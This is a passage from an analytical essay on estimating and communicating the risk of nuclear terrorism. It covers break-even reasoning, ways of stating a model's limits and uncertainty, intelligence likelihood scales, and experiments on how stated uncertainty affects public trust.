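The National Academies committee still thinks relative risks may be more useful to officials than absolute ones, and easier to explain. It wants analysts to address the decision an official faces, using a method others can repeat, and it treats the results as one consideration among several.

This is sensible advice for a nuclear security agency, but it doesn't help much with a national budget. A government can use a ranking of ten sites by risk to decide which one to protect first, but not to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on guards or on influenza vaccines. If nobody estimates the overall risk, officials will have to make that choice by intuition.

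No overall estimate is likely to satisfy the committee, though. Its follow-up report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says that a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, every way the present could lead to the outcome in question. The committee had already listed seven types of path to nuclear war and three types of nuclear terrorism, and acknowledged there could be others.

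### Ranges and comparisons

Many analysts fall between refusing to give a number and giving a single one. Rowe and Beard explain in their review that how accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its purpose. An insurer needs an accurate probability to set a price. A government choosing which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely, and several organisations may be able to cooperate if they agree on a rough upper limit.

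A range can show how uncertain an estimate is. Rowe and Beard cite one by Barrett and colleagues, who were 90 percent confident that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001 and 7 percent. The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom. Rowe and Beard say that officials and journalists often reduce a range to its midpoint or one of its ends, or take a wide range as a sign that the experts know too little to be worth listening to.

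They reply that a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention to a danger. That is reasonable if years of research have failed to rule out the high figure, but someone who had done no research could also give a range with a high upper limit. If officials always followed this advice, they would tend to give the most attention to the dangers they understood least.

People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. In one study that the National Academies committee describes, participants gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time. The ranges missed it 41 percent of the time, and 23 percent of the time after a round of feedback. An expert who gives a range for the risk of nuclear terrorism could be just as overconfident without anyone finding out.

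Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. In a 2020 paper, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared the risk from amateur biologists with the risk from powerful governments. In their model, anyone who wants to release a dangerous microbe has to complete a chain of steps, and better-resourced actors are more likely to succeed at each. They found that powerful actors are the more likely source of an attack when the chain is long, although there are far fewer of them. If the chain gets shorter, weaker actors can become the more likely source.

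To see why, suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 10 percent chance of completing any one step of a task, while a government laboratory has a 90 percent chance. If the task has five steps and everyone tries it once, the amateurs will average 0.01 successes in total and the laboratory 0.59. If a new technology cuts the number of steps to two, the amateurs will average ten successes and the laboratory 0.81.

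A regulator could conclude from this, without estimating the chance of an attack in any given year, that it should watch for products that let people skip difficult steps. The conclusion is fairly robust, because with five steps it would take about 59,000 amateurs to match the laboratory. But the comparison assumes that the steps are independent and that both kinds of actor are equally likely to try, and it isn't enough to determine how much the regulator should spend.

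### A break-even probability

To decide on spending without choosing an estimate, an analyst can work out how likely a danger would have to be for a programme to pay for itself. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would cause a loss of $1 trillion. It breaks even when

0.5 × annual probability × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

which gives an annual probability of 0.002, or 0.2 percent. That is about 2 percent over ten years. If the true probability is higher, the programme saves more than it costs on average.

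Scouras lists several estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism. In two of them, William Perry, a former US defence secretary, gave even odds of an attack within a decade, and David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, put the chance at under 1 percent. The table converts these and other estimates to annual figures, assuming the risk is the same every year. For Mueller, it uses a chance of one in a million per attempt and Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade.

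| Whose estimate | Annual probability | Above 0.2 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 10 to 20 percent | Yes |
| Allison and Perry | About 7 percent | Yes |
| Bunn | 3.4 percent | Yes |
| Lugar's respondents (median, any nuclear attack) | 2.2 percent | Yes |
| Albright | Under 0.1 percent | No |
| Mueller | Under 0.0001 percent | No |

An analyst can now tell an official that the programme is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above about 2 percent over ten years, provided that the cost, the loss and the reduction in risk are about right. The official doesn't have to decide between Garwin and Bunn, because both of their estimates support the programme. The exact size of Mueller's probability doesn't matter either, because it would reach the threshold of about 0.2 percent a year only if terrorists made 2,000 attempts every year.

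The official still has to decide whether Albright and Mueller are right to put the danger below 0.2 percent. Counting the rows in the table is a poor way to decide, since the forecasters may have influenced one another. The record since al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo appeared helps only a little. The chance of 35 years without an attack is about 93 percent if the annual risk is 0.2 percent, and about 30 percent if it is 3.4 percent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by roughly three to one, but it hardly distinguishes 0.2 percent from 0.02 percent.

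### Where break-even reasoning fails

The break-even method avoids one contested number by relying on two others. If the programme reduces the risk by only 5 percent, it pays for itself only if the annual probability is at least 2 percent, and the median answer to Lugar's survey is barely above that. If the reduction is 1 percent, the threshold rises to 10 percent a year, and only Garwin's estimate is high enough. Bunn's model could supply a figure for the reduction, but that figure would come from the same guesses the official was trying to avoid. Terrorists might also change their plans in response to the programme.

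The size of the loss is also uncertain. With Bunn's figure of $4 trillion, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.05 percent a year, and Albright's estimate could then be above or below it. The National Academies committee says that researchers poorly understand the long-term economic and political effects of an attack, which may be worse than the immediate damage. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States fought two long wars.

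Scouras objects to multiplying likelihood by consequences at all, because the product hides the difference between a rare catastrophe and frequent smaller losses. A 0.2 percent annual chance of losing $1 trillion has the same average cost as losing $2 billion every year. A government could absorb the steady loss fairly easily, so it might reasonably pay $2 billion a year to prevent the catastrophe even if its annual probability were below 0.2 percent.

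The method is almost useless when the possible loss is enormous. If someone values the loss at $1,000 trillion, the programme breaks even at an annual probability of one in 500,000. Nobody can tell from the available evidence whether an unprecedented event is more or less likely than that. An official using it would approve almost any programme that claimed to halve the risk, and would soon run out of money.

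It also fails when experts disagree about whether a policy helps or harms. The National Academies committee found that they still disagree about whether missile defences make the world safer. If a policy might raise the risk, no probability of war, however high, can justify it until someone has settled whether it would.

### Choices that hold across many estimates

Officials can also compare several programmes and look for one that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose they could instead spend $100 million a year on a programme that reduces the risk by a fifth. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the average annual gain or loss from each programme would be as follows.

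| Annual chance of an attack | $1 billion programme | $100 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero (Mueller) | Loses $1 billion | Loses $100 million |
| 0.1 percent (the most Albright allows) | Loses $500 million | Gains $100 million |
| 3.4 percent (Bunn) | Gains $16 billion | Gains $6.7 billion |

An official who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should choose the expensive programme, although the cheaper one looks safer because it pays for itself at any probability above 0.05 percent and never loses much. Choosing the cheaper programme gives up $9.3 billion a year if Bunn is right, while choosing the expensive one wastes an extra $900 million if Mueller is right.

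So a "robust" choice depends on which mistake the official most wants to avoid, and officials can disagree about that even if they accept every number in the table. It also depends on which estimates they include. Without Bunn's row and others like it, the cheaper programme would be the obvious choice, so somebody still has to judge which probabilities are plausible enough to include.

### Would a model without numbers still win a hearing?

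People can take a danger seriously without being told its probability. Bunn's 2008 testimony to the Senate followed the steps of his model but left out the figures. Ronald Reagan said that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, depressed him and strengthened his belief in deterrence. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, expresses danger in minutes to midnight. But Scouras points out that nobody has defined its scale, so ten minutes to midnight doesn't necessarily mean half the risk of five.

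Experiments suggest that the probability of a frightening outcome may affect people's reactions less than one would expect. The National Academies committee cites research in which people's efforts to avoid a painful electric shock changed relatively little when its probability fell from 99 to 1 percent. If officials react to the threat of a nuclear attack in the same way, a clear account of how one could happen might hold their attention about as well as a probability estimate, but it might also hold their attention when the danger is too small to deserve it.

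Rowe and Beard say that researchers sometimes give probabilities to raise awareness among groups that demand them, whether or not a probability is appropriate. They warn that people can easily misuse these figures later when deciding how to spend money. In a chapter of Scouras's book, Hellman uses a simple method to estimate that the risk of nuclear deterrence failing is on the order of 1 percent a year. He hopes this surprising result will persuade society to pay for more thorough research.

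Hellman's 2008 article, which may have led to the National Academies study, also estimated the annual chance of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 0.2 and 1 percent. It is impossible to tell whether this estimate or the article's call for a study persuaded anyone. If the estimate did help, it drew attention to a question that the committee later said an overall figure might do little to answer.

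## How should analysts state a model's limits, and do readers take notice?

Officials who ask for a probability will usually get one, whatever Downes and Hobbs advise, so analysts need to state its limits in a form readers can use. Bunn's opening warning that nobody can reliably calculate the risk is honest but doesn't help officials make decisions. It applies equally to every number in the article and leaves open whether the true figure might be 20 percent or 2 percent.

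### What is the model good enough for?

An analyst should begin by stating the model's purpose, because a model can be good enough for one question and useless for another. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model "adequate" if it can predict the features that matter as precisely as the question requires, even if the model isn't correct. For example, passengers can use a metro map to choose a train, but not to decide whether to walk, because it gets the distances between stations wrong.

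Bunn's event tree is probably adequate for finding out which steps of a plot most affect the total probability. It is much less suitable for choosing between site security and counterterrorism, because terrorists may respond to either in ways the tree leaves out. It isn't adequate for setting the size of a budget. An official would learn more from reading those judgements next to the 29 percent estimate than from a general warning that the number was rough.

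*The AQuA Book* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2025), a guide for analysts across government, similarly says that analysts must describe any limits on the use of their work and should state what it can and can't be used for. It also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a review. Bunn's estimate of 29 percent covered a decade that ended in 2016, so anyone who applies it to the next ten years is making a new forecast with a 2006 guess about how many capable terrorist groups exist.

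The guide requires analysts to describe a model's limits ("shall"), but the person who commissioned the work only "should" understand and apply them, which in the guide's terms means complying or explaining why not. An official who commissions an analysis can therefore ignore a sound caveat and still follow the guide by giving a reason.

### Values, structure and slips

An analyst should report doubt about a model's values (parameter uncertainty) separately from doubt about its parts (structural uncertainty), because more data may improve a value, but finding out how much the structure matters requires building a different model.

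Bunn's 40 percent chance that a group could make a working bomb shows the difference. His formula treats each attempt as a fresh chance, as if the group were rolling a die. But the 40 percent could instead express doubt about whether terrorists can do it at all. If they can, every group that gets the material will succeed, and if they can't, none will. On that reading, an attempt by groups that can build a bomb succeeds 14 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.7), and the chance of an attack in ten years, with six attempts, is

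0.4 × (1 − 0.86^6) = 0.24

The answer has fallen from 29 to 24 percent although every input has the same value as before.

Ord and colleagues think the usual division into parameters and structure is too crude, because it leaves out plain mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. Wider ranges on the inputs wouldn't have fixed either problem or caught the apparent slip in Bunn's counterterrorism example.

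### Where did each number come from?

A reader can't judge an input without knowing whether the analyst counted it, took it from another source or guessed it. The Government Analysis Function recommends an assumptions log that describes each assumption, its effect on the result and its reliability. The log also records when and why each assumption was made, and who approved it.

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a more compact method, NUSAP, in the 1980s and set it out in a 1990 book. It is named after the five things it records about a quantity: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is an overall judgement of the number's reliability. The pedigree describes how people produced the number and what kind of evidence they had. Two of Bunn's inputs might look like this, with the spreads chosen here for illustration.

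| | Attempts | Building a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 30 | 40 |
| Unit | Percent chance that a group tries in a given year | Percent chance that a group with the material makes a working bomb |
| Spread | 10 to 30 | 4 to 80 |
| Assessment | Weak | Very weak |
| Pedigree | Three to six known attempts in thirty group-years, raised to allow for hidden ones | One analyst's judgement, with a 1977 study that thought a small group might manage it |

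The table shows that one of the two values in Bunn's formula, 0.3 and 0.4, is based on a short record and the other on almost no evidence. The formula alone doesn't show this difference. The table also gives the units, which would have prevented some of the confusion between yearly and ten-year figures.

The labels "weak" and "very weak" are judgements too, and an analyst who wants a number to look good can choose generous ones. A sceptical reader should pay more attention to the pedigree, which is easier to check. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for government intelligence analysts, asks them to separate judgements that rely on available information from those that rely only on assumptions. By that test, most of what Bunn wrote about building a bomb belongs in the second group.

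### Changing the inputs and the structure

After listing a model's weak points, the analyst can test how much they affect the result. The table shows how Bunn's ten-year figure changes when one or two of his assumptions change and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Each group has a 10% chance of trying per year | 11% |
| A group with the material has a 4% chance of making a bomb | 3.3% |
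| Both of these together | 1.1% |
| A group with the material has an 80% chance of making a bomb | 51% |
| Terrorists either can make a bomb or can't | 24% |
| Groups always choose theft with an insider's help | 41% |

The last row replaces Bunn's fixed shares for the four routes with the assumption that terrorists pick the route he thinks most likely to work. This changes the model's structure and moves the answer by twelve points.

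An analyst who changed only one input at a time would put the low end at about 3 percent instead of about 1 percent. The full range, from about 1 to about 50 percent, is only the set of answers that a few defensible assumptions produce. Other assumptions could take the figure outside it. If no capable group exists, for example, the chance is close to zero. Nobody has shown that the range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure, though it is easy to describe it that way.

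Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in this kind of testing, and his colleagues have argued that it should cover how and why people made the model, as well as the model itself. They call this sensitivity auditing. An auditor looks for assumptions that the modellers didn't write down and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty to suit an argument. The auditor also asks whether the modellers chose the right thing to calculate, as well as whether they calculated it correctly. Someone auditing Bunn's model might ask why it covers only nuclear explosions and not attacks on reactors, whether hidden attempts justify his 30 percent, and whether Bunn, who has long campaigned for better site security, had a reason to prefer a high figure.

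In a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, Saltelli and a larger group told modellers to watch five things: assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. They used "hubris" mainly to mean the temptation to keep adding detail. A more detailed model may look more realistic, but every new part needs an input, and the answer can become less certain if those inputs are guesses. This is a difficulty for the model Downes and Hobbs would prefer, which needs more inputs than Bunn's.

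### The chance that the argument is wrong

Changing a model's structure covers only the alternatives an analyst has thought of. Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for the rest. When a report gives the probability of a disaster, they point out, it really gives the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. They write X for the disaster and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

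The vertical bar means "given". The total is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a model like Mueller's gives one in three billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in 1,000. The total is

0.99 × 1/3,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

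This total is about 30,000 times the model's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the model had given one in three trillion instead, the total would be almost the same.

Allowing for error raises the expected loss from about $7,000 a decade to about $240 million, which changes how an official should interpret Mueller's result.

Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think a 1 percent chance of a flaw isn't too high. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. A random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Many presumably didn't affect the conclusions. But a model that chains twenty barriers together and treats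 each as independent already has a known weakness.

Experts in much better understood subjects have also missed flaws. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, a safety analysis put the chance that it would destroy the planet by creating an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's thirty or so steps had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of failing, far more than the risk it estimated.

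The argument was flawed because it used the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't hidden a real danger. But it does suggest that experts can't be nearly as sure of their reasoning as such tiny numbers imply. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that physicists have overlooked something is far greater than that.

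### Where the formula helps, and where it doesn't

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the model's estimate. Ord and colleagues agree, but reply that this hardly matters when the estimate is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. It does matter for Bunn, whose estimate is much higher. If there is an even chance that his argument is flawed, the overall risk is 15 percent if the risk in that case is 1 percent, and about 40 percent if it is 50 percent. An analyst can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down without a view of how high the risk would be if the model is wrong.

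The hardest part of the formula to estimate is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model's argument is flawed. In the calculation for Mueller's model, one in 1,000 was only an example. Someone who stopped believing Mueller's argument might reasonably fall back on Bunn, who gives each attempt a 5.6 percent chance. The choice can decide whether an official should buy the imaginary $1 billion programme, which breaks even if the risk of an attack over ten years is about 2 percent. An official who would otherwise believe Bunn's ten-year figure of 29 percent should buy it if there is more than about a 7 percent chance that Mueller's argument is flawed, because 0.07 × 0.29 is about 0.02. If the official would fall back on one in 1,000 per attempt instead, the programme isn't worth buying even if the argument is certainly flawed.

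Another worry is that the method could make anything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Nuclear terrorism is different because people can describe how it might happen. But a campaigner could still choose an alarming figure for the risk if the model is wrong. Analysts who use the formula should therefore print their guesses for both the chance that the model is wrong and the risk if it is, so that readers can substitute their own.

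### More than one analyst

A group of experts can catch what one analyst misses, as long as its members don't just repeat one another. An organiser can have them estimate each step privately, discuss the answers and estimate again, as researchers did when modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report should also show each expert's estimate. If four experts say 5 percent and one says 80, the average is 20 percent, which none of them believes, and it is more useful to find out what the fifth expert knows or has misunderstood.

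Ord and colleagues suggest having a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real. For Mueller's chain, a red team might look for a plot that skips half the barriers. When a model gives a high risk, as Bunn's does, critics should instead try to show that the terrorists would fail.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence if they share an assumption. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 percent. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider gave reasons why any tiny black hole would vanish at once, then argued separately from the survival of dense stars that even a lasting one would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Analysts of nuclear terrorism lack such independent arguments, because almost every estimate depends on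 the same uncertain judgement about whether terrorists could build a bomb.

The simplest check is for someone else to redo the arithmetic. The Government Analysis Function requires an independent person to review every analysis, with more effort for more important work. It distinguishes checking that the analysts did what they planned from checking that the result suits its purpose. The first check would probably have quickly found the slip in Bunn's counterterrorism example.

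### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst might estimate a 50 percent chance of heads on a coin toss, and the same chance of a particular boxer winning a match when they know nothing about either fighter. Research won't change the estimate for the coin, but one look at the boxers could change the estimate for the match to 90 percent. Intelligence agencies try to convey this difference by reporting the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in that judgement.

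The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts a seven-step likelihood scale, with a percentage range for each step. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 percent and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55 percent. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "low confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. They must also explain why they are uncertain and what follows if an assumption is wrong.

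On that official scale, a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack is "unlikely", though many officials would be startled to learn that the word can cover almost one chance in three. The range from 1 to 50 percent spans four of the seven steps, so any single term would hide most of the analyst's uncertainty.

Britain has a similar system. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "Probability Yardstick" for likelihood and separate ratings for confidence. The ratings can also show readers how easily a judgement might change, which is the difference between the coin and the boxers.

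American readers have found the distinction hard to follow. A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that the 2015 rule "did not curtail the confusion or discord". Agencies disagreed about what a confidence level measured, senior officials asked what it meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The government released the paper in 2024, but it uses information only up to April 2019. It is also a call for reform, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many readers misunderstood.

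Separate confidence ratings work best for probabilities in the middle of the scale, such as Bunn's. The paper itself calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement. An analyst with little evidence shouldn't be almost certain. Ord and colleagues make the same point about very low probabilities. An analyst can't coherently give a one in three billion chance with low confidence, because the doubt should already have raised the figure.

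In 1976, a CIA article recounts, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines. According to NIU, it also graded source material with letters, and later dropped the trial. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes a single probability that takes the analyst's confidence into account. The analyst starts from how often similar events have happened, then moves towards their own judgement of the case, going further when their confidence is high. If past cases suggest 5 percent and the analyst's judgement is 29 percent, an analyst with low confidence might move a quarter of the way, to 11 percent. The result is easy to use, but a reader who sees only the 11 percent can't tell how weak the evidence was. The method also has no obvious starting point for an event that has never happened.

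### Bunn's result as a policy statement

ODNI also wants analysts to name signs that would change their judgement. Such signs are useful for a danger like nuclear terrorism because they give officials something to watch for when they can't check the forecast itself. With these signs added, Bunn's headline could become a short statement like this one.

> A rough model puts the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion somewhere in the world between 2006 and 2016 at anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, depending mainly on whether terrorists could build a bomb from stolen material. The analyst's own assumptions give 29 percent, or "unlikely" on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. Confidence in these figures is low because nobody has data on how often a group with enough material would succeed in building a bomb, and the model ignores how terrorists would respond to new defences. Other assumptions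 could take the answer outside the 1 to 50 percent range. Officials can use the model to see which steps of a plot matter most, but they should not use it to set a budget or to choose between site security and counterterrorism. The 29 percent estimate would fall to 16 percent if only one capable group remained, and close to zero if weapons specialists showed that such groups could not build a bomb. It would rise if investigators traced stolen uranium to a terrorist buyer. Analysts should review the estimate every two years, and nobody should use it after 2016.

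The order of information matters because people shorten what they quote. If the opening sentence gives the place, the period, the range and the most important assumption, a journalist who quotes only that sentence will still include them all. Bunn put his warning and his result in different parts of an article, so a writer could quote the result without the warning.

The 29 percent figure remains a weakness because it is the easiest part to copy. Downes and Hobbs would presumably leave out both numbers and keep the last two paragraphs. An analyst who agrees with them could still say which step matters most and what evidence would change the assessment, but the official would not know whether the analyst thought the danger was closer to one in two or one in a million.

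### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Analysts often fear that readers will take an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one of them, 1,122 participants read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who wrote the report.

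| What participants saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without clearly reducing their trust in it. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by about three-quarters of the typical spread in people's answers, and slightly lowered trust in the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 of that spread, and the verbal caveat by about 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

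The numbers and words in this comparison also differed in precision. The unemployment range ran about 5 percent either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" gave no size for the error, so participants who read the verbal version may have imagined a much larger one. This is still a reason to use numbers in practice, since an analyst who writes only that an estimate is "uncertain" leaves readers to guess how uncertain.

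A wide range doesn't necessarily destroy trust either. In another of the experiments, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They reported about as much trust as people who saw no range. When the article gave only the range, without the 116,000, trust fell by roughly a third of the typical spread in responses. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to keep Bunn's 29 percent next to the range. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" also reduced trust in that experiment but not clearly in the next, so small differences between formats may not be reliable.

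The researchers also worked with the BBC, which showed visitors to its news website different versions of a real article about unemployment. Among the 1,531 readers who answered the questions, those who saw the figure with a range found it slightly less certain than those who saw it without one, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people and figures about COVID-19. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

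Earlier research on environmental health risks, which are closer to the subject of most risk models, gave less reassuring results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that most people in a study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic thought a government that gave a range was being honest. In a follow-up, as many people disagreed as agreed, and about a third thought the range made the government look less competent. A later analysis that included this work found that 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of the opposite. Average trust in a source can therefore barely change even when some readers trust it more and others trust it less.

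### Do readers understand the uncertainty, or act on it?

A caveat should support trust and also explain how rough the number is, because a reader could trust an analyst completely and still misunderstand that.

Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers may overlook some statements of uncertainty. Adding the word "estimated" made no clear difference to how certain people thought a number was, so "an estimated 29 percent chance" would probably convey no more uncertainty than "a 29 percent chance". In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not reliably change how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed that there was a range but paid little attention to its size. They had no context for judging whether it was wide, and an unemployment figure that is out by 70,000 may not mean much to someone who doesn't work with such figures.

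If officials read the same way, they might treat "1 to 50 percent" much like "25 to 33 percent". An analyst can help by saying what each end of the range would mean for a decision. At 1 percent over ten years, the imaginary $1 billion programme would cost more than it saved, and at 50 percent it would save many times its cost. The official can then see that the uncertainty is large enough to affect the choice.

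These studies also provide little evidence about how readers respond to risk models. Most of the numbers described the present or the recent past and came from official reports or from statisticians whom many readers already trusted. In the BBC experiment, readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7 on average. People may react differently to a disputed forecast by an analyst they have never heard of. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future.

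Participants in the experiments also didn't have to make a decision. Friedman and colleagues did ask officials to judge military plans, but they showed everyone the same warning, so the results can't show what effect it had. A better test for risk models would be to give some officials Bunn's result with his general warning and others the same result with the longer statement, then ask them all to divide a budget between programmes. If the longer statement had no effect on the budgets, its main value would be to protect the analyst.

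### When caveats fail

Readers are most likely to miss a caveat that appears apart from the number it qualifies, such as the reactor study's footnote about early deaths. They can also easily skip a warning general enough to fit any model. Readers who need a figure for a form or a budget will use the number even if the warning is clearer.

The Government Analysis Function suggests that analysts whose models have many users could test their explanations on different groups of users. This would take little effort. An analyst could show ten officials the statement about Bunn's model, ask them a week later what it said, and rewrite it if most of them remembered only the figure of 29 percent.

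Opponents do read the caveats closely. Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers don't use uncertainty to dismiss numbers they dislike. When van der Bles and colleagues tested migration figures, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but adding a range or a caveat affected them no differently than people with positive views. Professional opponents may behave differently because they are looking for arguments. The nuclear winter modellers disclosed most of their simplifications, but the US Defense Department still cited the uncertainties and drew no new conclusion about its arsenal.

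Hiding a model's limits can also harm a subject, because outside reviewers can find them, as they did with the reactor study. One case of each is too few to show whether stating limits or hiding them generally does more harm.

Analysts can at least make a caveat harder to use as a dismissal by saying whether the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate, since "the model may be wrong" sounds like a reason to do nothing. The chance of error in Mueller's figure makes the danger greater than the model suggests, while error in Bunn's could make it either greater or smaller. An opponent who cites the uncertainty in Bunn's model as a reason to do nothing has to explain why the true figure should be near 1 percent and not near 50.
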